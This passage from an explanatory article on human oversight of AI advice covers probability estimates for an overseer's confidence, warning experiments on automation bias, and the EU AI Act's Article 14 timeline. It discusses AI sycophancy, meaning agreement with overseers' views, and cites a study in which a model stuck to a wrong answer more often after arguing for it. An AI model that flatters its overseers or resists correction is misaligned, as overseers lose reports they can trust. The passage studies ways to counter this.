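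The sample should include changes that the overseer blocked. An overseer who follows every warning can't learn how many were false without testing some of those changes.

### Asking for new evidence or the case against

To reduce overlap between the AI's evidence and their own, the overseer can tell the AI what they have read, but not what they concluded, and ask what else bears on the question. For example, an overseer who has read the test report might ask what is in the error logs. If the AI lists its points separately, the overseer can more easily set aside the ones they already knew.

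Users should ask the AI for evidence on both sides. In the number game that Batista and Griffiths ran, random examples were more useful than contradictory ones.

Many people instead ask for the strongest case against their view. A requested objection is weaker evidence than unprompted dissent, because an AI will usually find something to say against a safe change too. Suppose it produces a plausible objection to 95% of unsafe changes and 80% of safe ones. Hearing one should lower the overseer's confidence that a change is safe only from 70% to 66%, while an honest, unprompted "unsafe" would lower it to 21%.

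The objection becomes more useful once the overseer checks it. Suppose checking confirms a real fault in 60% of unsafe changes and never in safe ones. If the overseer finds a fault, they know the change is unsafe. If they find none, the likelihood ratio in favour of safety is 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5, and their confidence rises to 85%, which is enough to release in Case 2. This increase comes from a search that could have found a fault, so it doesn't depend on the AI's sincerity.

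This request also works better in a fresh session. Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet 4.6 a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, either by itself or with a full derivation containing one false step. When a user disputed the answer, the model was 29 to 41 percentage points less likely to abandon it if it had come with the derivation. An AI that has already argued for a change may similarly be less critical of its own reasoning.

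### Warnings about AI error

A warning can only affect how the overseer uses the AI's advice, not the AI's conformity or its overlap with the overseer. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings in three experiments in which people sorted fictional tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells.

An AI gave recommendations on the first 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all of which had the same mix of cells. Participants then sorted 25 more samples without the AI. The table shows how often they misclassified samples with that mix.

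| Experiment | What participants received | Errors with the AI's advice available | Errors later, without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | AI, "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| | AI, "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | AI, no accuracy figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 adults) | AI, general warning | 17% | 14% |
| | AI, no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 adults) | AI, general warning | 32% | 15% |
| | AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
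| | General warning but no AI | 4% (no advice) | 6% |

The general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes helped in the second experiment. In the third, it made no significant difference to decisions with the AI, and warned participants still made about eight times as many errors on these samples as people without AI. The warning did seem to reduce the habits they carried over, since their later errors did not differ significantly from those of the unassisted group.

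In the first experiment, stating the error rate worked better than giving no figure, but only in the second half of the assisted phase. The difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" was not statistically significant.

Participants followed bad advice even when they knew roughly how often the AI was wrong. In the third experiment, those who noticed errors estimated the error rate at about 20%, close to the true 16.7%, whether or not they had received a warning. People can't tell from an overall error rate which answers to doubt. Warning participants about the kind of sample the AI misjudged might have worked better, but no group received such a warning.

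These participants saw the advice and the sample together, so the experiments tested automation bias, not how much weight people give to agreement. A general warning could be the wrong remedy for sycophancy, because it also makes people doubt the AI's dissent. In Case 1, an honest objection from an AI that is 90% accurate should lower an overseer's confidence from 85% to 39%, so they should hold the change back. If a training course has persuaded them that the AI is only 75% accurate, their confidence falls only to 65% and they release the change. A better warning would tell overseers to discount the AI's agreement but keep taking its objections seriously.

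### The duty in Article 14

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable human overseers to stay aware of automation bias, understand each system's limits, and interpret, disregard, or override its output.

This duty does not apply yet. The Act originally set a date of 2 August 2026 for many high-risk systems, but the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments the EU adopted in 2026, postponed it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. AKOS's *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's account of the original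 proposal, lists Article 14 among the provisions whose dates would move.

Being aware of the problem is unlikely to be enough. Participants who were warned in the third experiment still followed the AI's mistakes, and knowing about sycophancy did not fully protect even the ideal reasoners that Chandra and colleagues simulated. A provider could do more by building other practices into the system, such as hiding the overseer's opinion from the AI and checking a random sample of agreements.

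The Act requires more than awareness for one use, the remote identification of people from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control.
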